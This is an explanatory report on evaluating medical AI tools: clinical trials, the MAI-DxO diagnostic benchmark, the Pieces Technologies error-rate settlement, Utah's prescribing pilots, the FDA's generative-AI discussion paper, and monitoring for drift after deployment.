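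Some recent trials found no clear gain from AI in detecting adenomas. In *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, ten German doctors, each with more than ten years' experience, found adenomas in 34.5% of patients with the software and 32.9% without it. In a trial of people with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of bowel cancer, the rates were 34% with AI and 31% without. According to AGA's *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds*, the investigators warned that this does not prove the two methods equivalent. The same warning applies to the German trial, where a standard calculation gives an interval for the software's effect from about 5 percentage points worse to 8 points better.

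The Taiwanese colonoscopy trial shows that a non-inferiority test can set a low bar. Hsu and colleagues chose a margin of ten percentage points, so software that lowered the detection rate by four points could have passed. A margin this lenient is hard to justify for a product whose purpose is to find more adenomas. The detection rate was 58.5% with the software and 53.3% without it, a difference of 5.2 points (interval −0.1 to 10.5). That interval includes the 8.4-point increase the team had hoped for but is too wide to confirm it.

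Doctors' skill probably explains part of the variation between trials. In Taiwan, less experienced doctors using the software found adenomas in 58.0% of patients, compared with 47.9% without it, while the gain among senior doctors was not significant. A clinic with experienced staff may therefore benefit little from a product that did well in the pooled trials.

### Whether trials are too slow for changing software

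Companies can update software several times during a trial. MASAI enrolled its first participants in April 2021, and its main result appeared almost five years later. The trial tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), and a programme that buys the product today may well get a newer version. *AI as an intervention* recommends using silent trials and careful analysis of existing data to choose which models deserve a randomized trial.

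Much of the delay in MASAI came from waiting two years to count the cancers that appear within that time, not from the software. When outcomes come sooner, investigators can work much faster by building the trial into routine care. Woznitza and colleagues collected 97,731 X-rays in less than 18 months by randomizing days, taking outcomes from existing records, and not seeking each patient's consent. Notices told patients how to opt out, and one patient did. Tsai and colleagues assigned patients by medical record number and included 13,631 in about seven months.

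Some results also hold for later versions of the software. In LungIMPACT, qXR marked the X-rays of 503 of the 558 people with lung cancer as abnormal, so a more accurate version could not have moved many more of them up the queue, and the delays later in the process would remain.

MASAI's result depends more on the software itself, because a worse version could give dangerous cancers a low score, leaving only one radiologist to read those mammograms. A screening programme could test each new version on the trial's stored mammograms, since investigators know which women later developed interval cancers, and reject any update that does worse than the original. This would take days rather than the years needed for a new trial. The test would not show whether radiologists respond differently to the new version, so a large change in how the product works would still justify another trial.

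Consent requirements can limit what a trial in routine care is able to test. Because patients in LungIMPACT had not given individual consent, the researchers let staff see the program's findings in both groups and randomized only the prioritization. The trial therefore can't show whether having the program leads to earlier diagnosis than not having it, which a hospital would want to know before buying it. Tsai and colleagues sought consent from the doctors instead of the patients, which allowed them to compare care with and without the alerts.

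## Testing generative AI and checking advertised error rates

The programs in those trials produce a score, a flag or a yes-or-no result, which investigators can count as right or wrong. A generative system produces text, such as a summary of a hospital stay, a list of possible diagnoses or advice to a patient, and the accuracy of text is harder to measure. At least one company has advertised an error rate so low that an ordinary study could not confirm it.

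### Why open-ended output is harder to score

Two careful doctors can write different but equally good summaries of the same hospital stay, so an evaluator can't mark an AI-generated summary against an answer key. A reviewer has to judge whether each statement is true, whether anything important is missing and how much harm a mistake could do. Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, gives the example of software that summarises a conversation between a patient and a clinician and adds a diagnosis neither of them discussed. A reviewer who saw only the summary would not notice that the diagnosis had been added.

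Expert reviewers are slow and expensive, so some evaluators use a second language model to grade the output. Its mistakes matter most when errors are rare. If one summary in 10,000 contains a dangerous error, and the grading model flags all of these but also wrongly flags one good summary in 1,000, the measured error rate will be about 11 times the true rate. A grading model that misses errors would make the product look better than it is.

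A system can also give different answers when asked the same question again. An average accuracy of 90% could mean that it always gets the same nine cases in ten right, or that it gets every case right nine times in ten. In the second situation, it would get all five repeats of a case right only 59% of the time. A company can't tell these situations apart if it asks each question only once. If it runs the whole test several times, it can publish just the best result.

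Data leakage is also harder to rule out. Researchers who build their own model can check whether the training data included the test questions, but a company that licenses a model from a large AI developer often can't, because it doesn't know what was in the training data.

Licensing a model creates another difficulty because the developer can change the model after the medical company has tested its product. HLTH (2026) reported that performance can shift when the model's version, written instructions or output filters change.

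### Microsoft's test on simulated cases

Microsoft avoided part of the scoring problem by testing whether its system could reach a known diagnosis. The system, MAI-DxO, described in an October 2026 paper in *Science*, has one language model play five doctors. One ranks the three most likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the favoured diagnosis, one tracks costs and one checks the work.

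The Chinese news site 凤凰网 retells a case from the paper in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026). A patient had weak legs, frequent falls, easy bruising, bleeding gums and loose teeth that fell out. GPT-5 alone investigated a nerve disorder, ordered a series of tests and gave a vague explanation involving several causes. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

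*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduced SDBench, a set of exercises that Microsoft made from 304 hard cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In each exercise, a doctor or program starts with a short description of the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A "gatekeeper" language model holds the case file and reveals only what the participant asks for. If the participant orders a test that the real doctors never did, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. Another language model decides whether the final diagnosis is close enough to the published one.

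A second set represented ordinary emergency visits and came from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The physicians in the comparison were generalists. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports the main results, and the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) adds the figure for physicians who had no reference materials.

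| Comparison | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases, physicians without references | 83% | 22% | 3.8 |
| Very hard cases, physicians with textbooks and web search | 83% | 36% | 2.3 |
| Typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 1.7 |

These gaps are too large to be due to chance. With 304 cases, the 95% confidence interval for 83% is about 78% to 87%. Microsoft estimated that the system also cost less because it ordered fewer or cheaper tests.

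The system's lead depends heavily on what help the physicians were allowed to use. In June 2025 Microsoft announced that an earlier version had scored up to 85%. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) described this as more than four times the physicians' rate, but those physicians could not use search engines or any other outside help. The 2026 study made a fairer comparison by letting some physicians look things up, and the system's lead on the hard cases fell to 2.3 times.

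Even this comparison leaves out specialists and medical teams. A generalist who suspected a rare disease would normally refer the patient to a specialist or discuss the case with a team. The result therefore shows that MAI-DxO beats generalists working alone on these exercises. A hospital with specialists on call can't infer that MAI-DxO would improve on their diagnoses.

The hard cases also all ended in a diagnosis that a leading journal's editors considered worth publishing. A system could do well on them by favouring rare diseases, but doing so would lead to needless tests and worry in a clinic where most patients have something common. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* raised this concern about the 2025 version. MAI-DxO scored almost as well on the emergency cases, which partly answers the concern.

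The journal's cases are published, so a recent model may have learned some of the answers in training. It is less likely to have been trained on the emergency records, because only registered researchers can download them.

*微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (凤凰网, 2026) attributes much of the improvement to better underlying models, with a further gain from the five-doctor arrangement. The best results used OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so a hospital that ran MAI-DxO with a different model could not assume it would get 83%.

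No patient took part, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft has arranged the obvious next test, a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess. Because that hospital also supplied the emergency records, good results there would still need confirmation elsewhere.

### Tests with clinicians and with the public

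*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) examined the use of a generative system in ordinary care, covering 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Some clinicians had a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that reviewed their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent physicians rated a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

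This is a much smaller effect than the gap between MAI-DxO and the physicians it was compared with, partly because the tool could only advise and clinicians could ignore it. The result is also more useful to a clinic deciding whether to buy such a tool, because it comes from real visits. However, OpenAI helped run the study, and patients' reports of how they felt afterwards did not differ significantly.

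Members of the public may get much less from a chatbot than its test scores suggest. Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford tested this independently in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. They randomly assigned each person to use either one of three language models or whatever source they would normally use at home.

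| | Names a relevant condition | Chooses the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group. Some left out important symptoms, and others did not pick the right suggestion when the chatbot offered it among several. The researchers also had another language model play the patient, but those simulated conversations did not predict how badly real users would do. This is a reason for caution about any test in which software plays the patient, including SDBench.

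The chatbots in the experiment (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are several generations old. Newer ones may ask better questions and explain their advice more clearly, which would narrow the gap. But the older models already named conditions almost perfectly when tested alone, so a company can learn whether its product narrows the gap only by testing it with ordinary people.

### The advertised error rate of Pieces Technologies

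Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells software that summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000 and a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001%. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement that a generative system makes up. Both limits are the same, since 0.001% is 1 in 100,000, so a buyer would need the company's definitions to know whether the rates describe two kinds of error or one.

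In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces. At least four large Texas hospitals had been sending the company patient data in real time. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the state alleged that the advertised error rates were "likely inaccurate" and that Pieces may have broken the state's law against deceptive trade practices. Paxton's office went further in its press release and wrote that its investigation had found deceptive claims.

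Pieces denied any wrongdoing. It told HIPAA Journal that it "believes strongly that it has accurately set forth its hallucination rate" and that the press release misrepresented the agreement. The settlement was an assurance of voluntary compliance, in which a company promises to follow certain rules. The news site Healthcare Dive reported that the settlement involved no payment.

Pieces's main promise is to state clearly in its advertising what its accuracy measures mean or to have an independent auditor substantiate them, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. The agreement lasts five years, but the state can end it after one year if Pieces asks.

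No court ruled on the error rate Pieces advertised, so the settlement doesn't establish whether it was accurate. The terms do address the main problem for a buyer, which is that the rate depends on how errors are defined and counted. "Severe" could mean an error that might kill the patient, such as leaving out a drug allergy, or any error that might change treatment. The company also has to say whether it counts errors before or after a human reviewer corrects them. Each choice could make the rate many times higher or lower without any change to the software.

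### How many outputs someone would have to check

Suppose Pieces and its customers agreed on a definition, and reviewers checked a random sample of summaries and found no severe errors. The true rate could still be above zero, because the sample might have missed the bad ones. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n summaries is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that would produce such a sample only 5% of the time. To find it, set the expression equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

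n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −3.0

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

p = 3 ÷ n

If n checks find no errors, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The limit is 3% after 100 checks with no errors and 0.3% after 1,000. Supporting a claim of less than 1 severe error per 100,000 summaries therefore requires checking 300,000 summaries and finding no severe errors.

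If reviewers do find errors, they need a larger sample.

| Severe errors found | 95% upper limit on the rate | Summaries needed to support "under 1 in 100,000" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | About 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | About 630,000 |

Even a product that meets its advertised error rate could easily fail the test. If the true rate were 1 in 200,000, half the advertised rate, reviewers would still have a 78% chance of finding at least one severe error in 300,000 summaries, and the company would then have to keep checking.

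Checking 300,000 summaries at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. Pieces had enough summaries for such a test. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company's software had written more than 5.4 million. At the advertised rate, fewer than 54 of those would contain a severe error. At ten times that rate, about 540 would, and a hospital that saw only its own share might not notice the difference.

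The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every severe error. If they catch only 80%, they have to check 375,000 summaries instead of 300,000. If they mistake one good summary in 10,000 for a severe error, they will report about 30 errors in 300,000 summaries even if there are none, and someone will have to recheck each one.

Disproving such a claim takes far less work. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, a random sample of 3,000 summaries would have only a 3% chance of containing a severe error. A hospital that found one would have good reason to doubt the advertised figure, and if it found two, it could be almost certain the figure was wrong. Checking 3,000 summaries at five minutes each takes 250 hours, which a large hospital could manage.

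### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is using small samples of this kind to decide how much to trust an AI system that prescribes drugs. A state-approved pilot that began in October 2026 lets software from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The software can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

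An earlier Utah pilot, run by Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician reviews the first 250 renewals in each drug class, then a random sample of about 10%. If the physicians find no errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the error rate for each stage.

| Stage | Clean checks | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
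| Nolla, before prescriptions go out without approval | 100 | 3% |
| Doctronic, for each class of drug | 250 | 1.2% |
| Nolla, before weekly sampling begins | 500 | 0.6% |

A system with a perfect record on its first 100 patients could therefore still get up to three prescriptions in every 100 wrong afterward. That may be acceptable for a skin cream, since most mistakes would cause irritation or leave the acne untreated. Physicians will also review the next 400 decisions, but only after patients have received their prescriptions.

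Doctronic claims that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, according to Deseret News (2026). Even 250 reviews with no disagreements would not quite confirm this, because the upper limit on the disagreement rate would be 1.2%, slightly above the claimed 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no disagreements in 250 reviews would be only about 8%. Reviewers should therefore expect a few disagreements, and the pilot's rules need to specify how many are acceptable.

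All of these samples are too small to detect a rare but dangerous error, such as one that occurs in 1 in 10,000 cases. Utah limits that risk mainly by restricting what the software can prescribe. The counts apply only to the version that the physicians reviewed, so a major update would be a reason to restart them. Physicians who review only the prescriptions won't learn which patients the software wrongly turned away.

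According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a company can propose benchmarks, but the office and the relevant regulator must approve them, with advice from clinical reviewers, and the state publishes the final agreement. The Utah Medical Board has still raised concerns about how the prescribing pilots are supervised, and the office has met with the board to discuss them.

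### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA is still deciding what evidence to ask for on generative AI devices. On August 18, 2026, it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. The paper is not guidance and does not propose any change of policy. Generative products can already reach the market in some cases. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes an UpDoc product that obtained 510(k) clearance in December 2025. The product uses a language model for the conversation, but a fixed protocol determines the medical content.

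The paper suggests judging the risk of each function by how independently the software acts and how much harm could follow from relying on a wrong output. Independence has four levels: the software gives information, directs someone towards an action, acts under a clinician's supervision, or acts alone. Harm ranges from limited to severe. Telling someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital ranks as high risk, although the software only gives advice. Prescribing an antibiotic for a confirmed throat infection without a doctor ranks as lower risk than ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke without one. By the same logic, Nolla's software would rank high for independence but low for potential harm.

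The amount of testing would depend on the risk. Companies would begin with benchmarking, which means running the finished product through many standard tests without patients. The FDA lists ten things to test, including recognising emergencies, staying within the intended use when a user tries to manipulate the software, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses, and giving consistent answers when someone repeats or rewords a question. Sending everyone to the emergency department or refusing too many reasonable requests would count as a failure.

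The FDA acknowledges that public benchmarks may have leaked into training data. It also suggests that graders, whether people or language models, should be independent of both the company and the model's developer.

Benchmarks can't show how the product performs in use, so the paper describes five forms of clinical confirmation, in order of increasing rigour.

| Form | What evaluators do | Main gap for a conversational system |
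|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Run it on past patients' data | Nobody can answer a question that the original clinician did not ask |
| Shadow deployment (silent deployment) | Run it on live cases and hide the output | Patients can't reply to questions they never see |
| Standardised patients | Have trained actors talk to it | Actors know their symptoms and describe them consistently |
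| Clinician adjudication | Have clinicians judge how it handled real cases | Clinicians may disagree about what was right |
| Prospective study | Test it on new patients, sometimes in a randomized trial | It takes longest and costs most |

For questions with no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the software with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a "median clinician in practice". The choice matters because a panel can discuss a case at length and will usually do better than a typical doctor working alone. A product could therefore beat the median clinician and still fall well short of the panel. MAI-DxO's results show how much a score depends on the comparison.

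The FDA also suggests a voluntary file in which the developer of a general-purpose model could confidentially describe its training data, known medical failures and plans for telling customers about updates. Medical companies could refer to the file in their applications but would still have to test their finished products. The FDA notes that model developers have little incentive to take part.

### Reactions to the paper

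More than 500 comments had arrived by early November, and RAPS's *GenAI* describes their advice as widely varied. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supports the two axes but wants objective criteria for placing a product on them. Without such criteria, it argues, two companies with similar products could face very different requirements because of small differences in how they describe them. It also opposes treating a product as riskier just because patients use it.

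The Chamber also objects to the word "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability. It would rather have companies show that a product performs particular tasks safely. The objection has some merit. Licensing boards can rely on a sample of questions because doctors who pass an exam probably have related skills that it did not cover. But a language model can score well on one task and fail at a similar one, as happened in the Oxford experiment when real people took over the conversation. A good average across ten benchmarks would therefore be weak evidence about an eleventh task.

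Lawyers found gaps in the FDA's framework. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the framework does not settle which generative functions count as devices, or how much evidence each level of risk would require. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) adds that companies must set a passing score before testing, but that the FDA does not explain how to set one for software whose answers vary.

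Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups asked the FDA to hold developers accountable for safety and performance. They argued that developers are best placed to evaluate their own products. Their argument is reasonable for rare errors, because no single hospital sees enough of them to measure how often they occur. But a developer that does all the checking is judging its own work, so hospitals would still need an outside check or access to the data.

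The most contested idea is that the FDA might "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a product's benefits and risks if the company monitors it closely after sale. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, strongly supports this, arguing that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring continues as the product changes. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered a similar arrangement for other devices but has been reluctant to follow through, and that the agency may need new legal powers to enforce the monitoring.

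The rule of three supports part of the argument for monitoring products after sale. No company could check 300,000 outputs in a trial before sale, but a widely used product generates that many in ordinary work. Monitoring is therefore the only realistic way to measure the rate of very rare errors.

When errors are less rare, relying on monitoring after sale instead of testing beforehand can harm patients. Suppose a product makes a severe error once in 1,000 outputs, hospitals use it 10,000 times a week, and reviewers check a random 100 outputs each week. About ten severe errors would occur each week, but the reviewers would have less than a 10% chance of seeing one. On average, they would take ten weeks to find the first, by which time about 100 would have occurred. Checking 3,000 outputs before sale would have had a 95% chance of revealing the problem. The FDA could reasonably require a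 study of that size while accepting uncertainty about errors too rare for it to find.

The FDA already runs a small version of the exchange in a pilot called TEMPO, which lets companies collect data from real use without first obtaining authorisation. MedTech Dive reports that one participant, Limbic, provides talking therapy by telephone with an AI voice. Covington points out that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance years later, so formal policy on generative products could take months or years.

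## What happens after a tool is in use

The FDA has suggested accepting less evidence before generative devices are sold in return for monitoring them afterwards. This protects patients only if someone notices when a tool goes wrong. The FDA learns of most problems from reports of single incidents, and wrong diagnoses are seldom reported. Hospitals can monitor their own tools more closely, but few have the staff to do it well. The results can also mislead them, because a successful tool can look inaccurate once clinicians act on its output.

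### How problems reach the FDA

US manufacturers must report to the FDA when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. Hospitals have reporting duties too, and clinicians can file reports voluntarily. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to AI devices. Of these, 594 concerned two products, a laboratory instrument that identifies bacteria and a home blood glucose monitor. Two reports concerned triage software, the category that includes BriefCase-Triage.

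When a whole category has only two reports, the software may still have made more than two mistakes. If a program fails to flag a clot and the radiologist misses it too, the case looks like an ordinary human error, and often nobody learns of it at all. One error came to light in 2019 only because the patient came back with severe chest pain. A HeartFlow analysis of the patient's heart arteries had been negative, but a later CT scan showed that the result was wrong. The company investigated and blamed one of its analysts, not the software.

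Staff may also not know how to file a report, or may work where reporting is unusual, according to *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*. Even if staff reported every incident, they would miss some faults that are visible only across many patients. If a program estimates an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy, the estimate may still be right, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If it estimates an 80% chance for each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly calibrated, but as Babic and colleagues point out, no single case would reveal that.

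The reports that do arrive often lack basic facts. None of the 943 included the location of the event, and about a third had no date. Two recorded a death, but neither description suggested that the device was involved. The database also doesn't record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the number of reports.

A more recent count has the same limits. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list. At least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Sixteen reports alleged that Medtronic's heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed one. Outsiders can't check either account without the heart recordings.

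### Recalls and the evidence behind recalled devices

In a recall, a company removes or corrects a product that breaks the FDA's rules. Most recalls are voluntary, and a company can often correct software with an update.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the FDA's recall database for 950 AI devices. They found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Of those events, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the share reported for all 510(k) devices.

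The 43% is a share of recalls, not of devices, and about 3.4% of the devices had a recall in their first year. The comparison with other devices is uneven because many AI products are new. A product cleared 18 months ago has had little time to have a late recall, so when a list contains many recent products, most of the recalls it shows will be early. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

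Lee and colleagues also found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest investors may push these companies to launch early. Large companies may also have more customers to notice faults and more staff to handle recalls.

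A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found weaker evidence that missing validation leads to recalls. It followed the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had surveyed. Companies had recalled 43 of them by August 2024.

| Clinical performance study in the FDA's public files | Devices | Recalled |
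|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Company did none | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a reported study had about three times the recall rate of the others, but much of that gap may come from the type of product. Companies recalled 12.1% of the devices that combine software with equipment, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices. A scanner has more parts that can fail, and its maker may have had no reason to run a clinical study.

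After Ren and colleagues adjusted for this and other differences, devices with no information had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with a study. The 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference. Ren and colleagues still reported an increased risk because they had decided to count any factor with at least an 80% probability of raising the rate. Neither team could show that requiring a clinical study before sale prevents recalls, though it may well prevent some.

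Recalls do catch some inaccurate products. Lee and colleagues attributed 109 of the 182 events to diagnostic or measurement errors, based on the causes manufacturers gave. But *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examined the official root causes of 162 recalls. The most common was "software design", at 42%, and in another 23% the company was still investigating. No official category covers tools that are less accurate than their makers claimed, or that fail in one group of patients.

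A clean record is even harder to interpret. Of the 43 recalled devices in the Milan and Bern study, 22 had no matching incident report in MAUDE and no safety notice in the databases of 18 European countries, so a hospital checking those sources would have found no warning. A company can also fix a fault through a routine update without anyone labeling it a recall.

### Drift after an equipment update

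A tool's accuracy can change even if its developer changes nothing. Researchers ran Mia, a CE-marked mammography program, on three years of stored images from a Scottish screening service. During that period, the service updated the software on four of its five mammography machines, each at a different time, while Mia stayed the same.

| | Before the machine's update | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Women flagged by Mia, monthly range | 8% to 13% | 24% to 39% |
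| Women flagged by the first human reader, monthly range | 4% to 7% | 3% to 8% |

Mia's flag rate jumped on each machine when that machine was updated, so a change in the women attending is an unlikely explanation. The new images hardly affected the human readers. The researchers responded by setting a higher threshold for updated machines (0.43 instead of 0.27). Mia then flagged 13% of women overall and 91% of the cancers that screening had found.

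The test used stored images, so no woman had an unnecessary appointment. In live use, the service would suddenly have had about three times as many flags to review. Mia's maker would have given no notice, because it had changed nothing. A hospital therefore needs to record updates to its scanners as well as to its AI.

Google's mammography program had a similar problem in a silent deployment at 12 London screening sites in 2023. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, who describe the deployment in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), had used images from 2016 to choose the threshold for flagging a woman. In roughly the first two weeks, the program flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The team raised the threshold, and the program's rates fell to 6.7%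 and 10%. Its AUROC, measured breast by breast, was 0.98 in both the old and the new data, so it still ranked the images as well as before.

Both cases involved a change in the images, which a new threshold could largely correct. Babic and colleagues distinguish this from concept drift, in which the same inputs become associated with different outcomes. For example, if a new treatment lowers the risk for a high-risk group, a model trained on patients from before the treatment will overestimate that group's risk, even though their records look the same.

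### Why a tool that works can look worse

Some tools predict an event that clinicians then try to prevent. If the clinicians succeed, the prediction appears to have been wrong. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe how a model's success can make it appear less accurate.

Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients as likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure. Without treatment, 100 of the flagged patients and 25 of the others would develop it. Clinicians then treat everyone the model flags and prevent it in 60 of those 100.

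| | Nobody acts on the flags | Clinicians treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Events among the 200 flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Events among the other 800 | 25 | 25 |
| PPV | 100 ÷ 200 = 50% | 40 ÷ 200 = 20% |
| Sensitivity | 100 ÷ 125 = 80% | 40 ÷ 65 = 62% |
| Total events | 125 | 65 |

The model's measured accuracy has fallen sharply, although it makes the same predictions as before and 60 fewer patients have come to harm. A hospital that looked only at accuracy might switch the model off.

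Retraining the model on the new data could be worse. The retrained model would estimate a 20% risk for patients like the 200, whose risk without treatment is 50%. If it then stopped flagging them, clinicians might stop treating them and the events would return. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* describes a simulation study in which using such models disrupted both existing and later models. The study's lead author recommends that hospitals track which patients a model's predictions have affected.

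A harmful model can also appear accurate. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates a patient's chance of surviving on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If the model predicts a 9% chance and doctors withhold ECMO from anyone below 10%, the patient will probably die, and the death will count as a correct prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that a model can harm a group of patients in this way while still ranking patients well. It also proves that if a model is well calibrated before and after a hospital starts using it, its use has not changed outcomes.

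These effects matter most for predictions about the future. Treatment can't change whether a clot was visible on yesterday's scan, so a hospital can measure the accuracy of a clot detector without this problem.

For predictive models, one simple remedy is to look only at untreated patients. Most of them are low-risk, however, so they provide little evidence about the model's high scores. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that the method can still work if investigators compare patients with similar predicted risks and either of two conditions holds. Either doctors' treatment choices are unrelated to underlying risk among patients with similar records, or any bias in those choices stays constant over time. If clinicians trust the model enough to treat nearly everyone it flags, few untreated high-risk patients remain, and a real decline in the model's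 performance takes longer to detect.

A trial that randomly assigns wards or hospitals to use the model avoids these assumptions, but few hospitals could keep such a trial running for years. Balcarcel and colleagues also suggest recording how often clinicians follow the model's advice. If they usually follow it and the predicted events become rarer, the apparent loss of accuracy may mean that the model is helping to prevent those events.

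### What hospitals can monitor

Confirmed diagnoses arrive late or not at all, so hospitals often have to rely on indirect signs of a tool's accuracy. In *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, Okunola lists changes in a model's inputs and outputs among the signs hospitals can track, but warns that these may not reveal a decline in performance that matters to patients.

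| What the hospital tracks | What a change may reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' ages, scanner models and missing data | New kinds of patient or equipment | A change in what the same data mean |
| Share of patients flagged | A threshold that no longer fits, as with Mia | More missed cases offset by more false alarms |
| Share of cases the tool can't process | Poor images or a broken data connection | Errors in the cases it does process |
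| How often clinicians disagree with the tool | Falling accuracy or falling trust | Mistakes that the clinician and the tool both make |

The flag rate is easy to track and can reveal a large change quickly. In a screening service with 1,000 women a month and a usual flag rate of 10%, the monthly figure would normally vary between about 8% and 12% by chance alone. A jump to 24% would be noticeable within days.

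A fall in sensitivity takes far longer to detect. If screening finds eight cancers per 1,000 women, the same service has only eight cancers a month to check the tool against. By a standard calculation, it would need about 86 cancers, or almost 11 months of screening, for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. Even then, the count would leave out cancers that both the readers and the tool missed. Kelly and colleagues' silent deployment included only 73 cancers in 9,266 women, and they found that results varied so much from week to week that drift was hard to detect.

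Checking more often produces more false alarms. If a hospital runs a statistical test every week and investigates any result that would occur by chance 5% of the time, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. With a stricter limit of three standard deviations, the chance is about 13%, but smaller declines take longer to notice. It makes sense to check the flag rate weekly with a strict limit, review accuracy once or twice a year, and run an extra check after any update to the tool or the equipment.

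Finding the cases a tool missed is the time-consuming part of checking its accuracy. If a clot detector had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 3% of a hospital's scans showed a clot, about one in 290 unflagged scans would contain a clot the tool missed. At five minutes a scan, a radiologist would spend about 24 hours finding each one.

Hospitals generally pay that cost themselves. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) lists cost, lack of technical skill and lack of financial incentive among the reasons a hospital might not evaluate its models thoroughly. Local evaluation was more common in hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or had built their own models.

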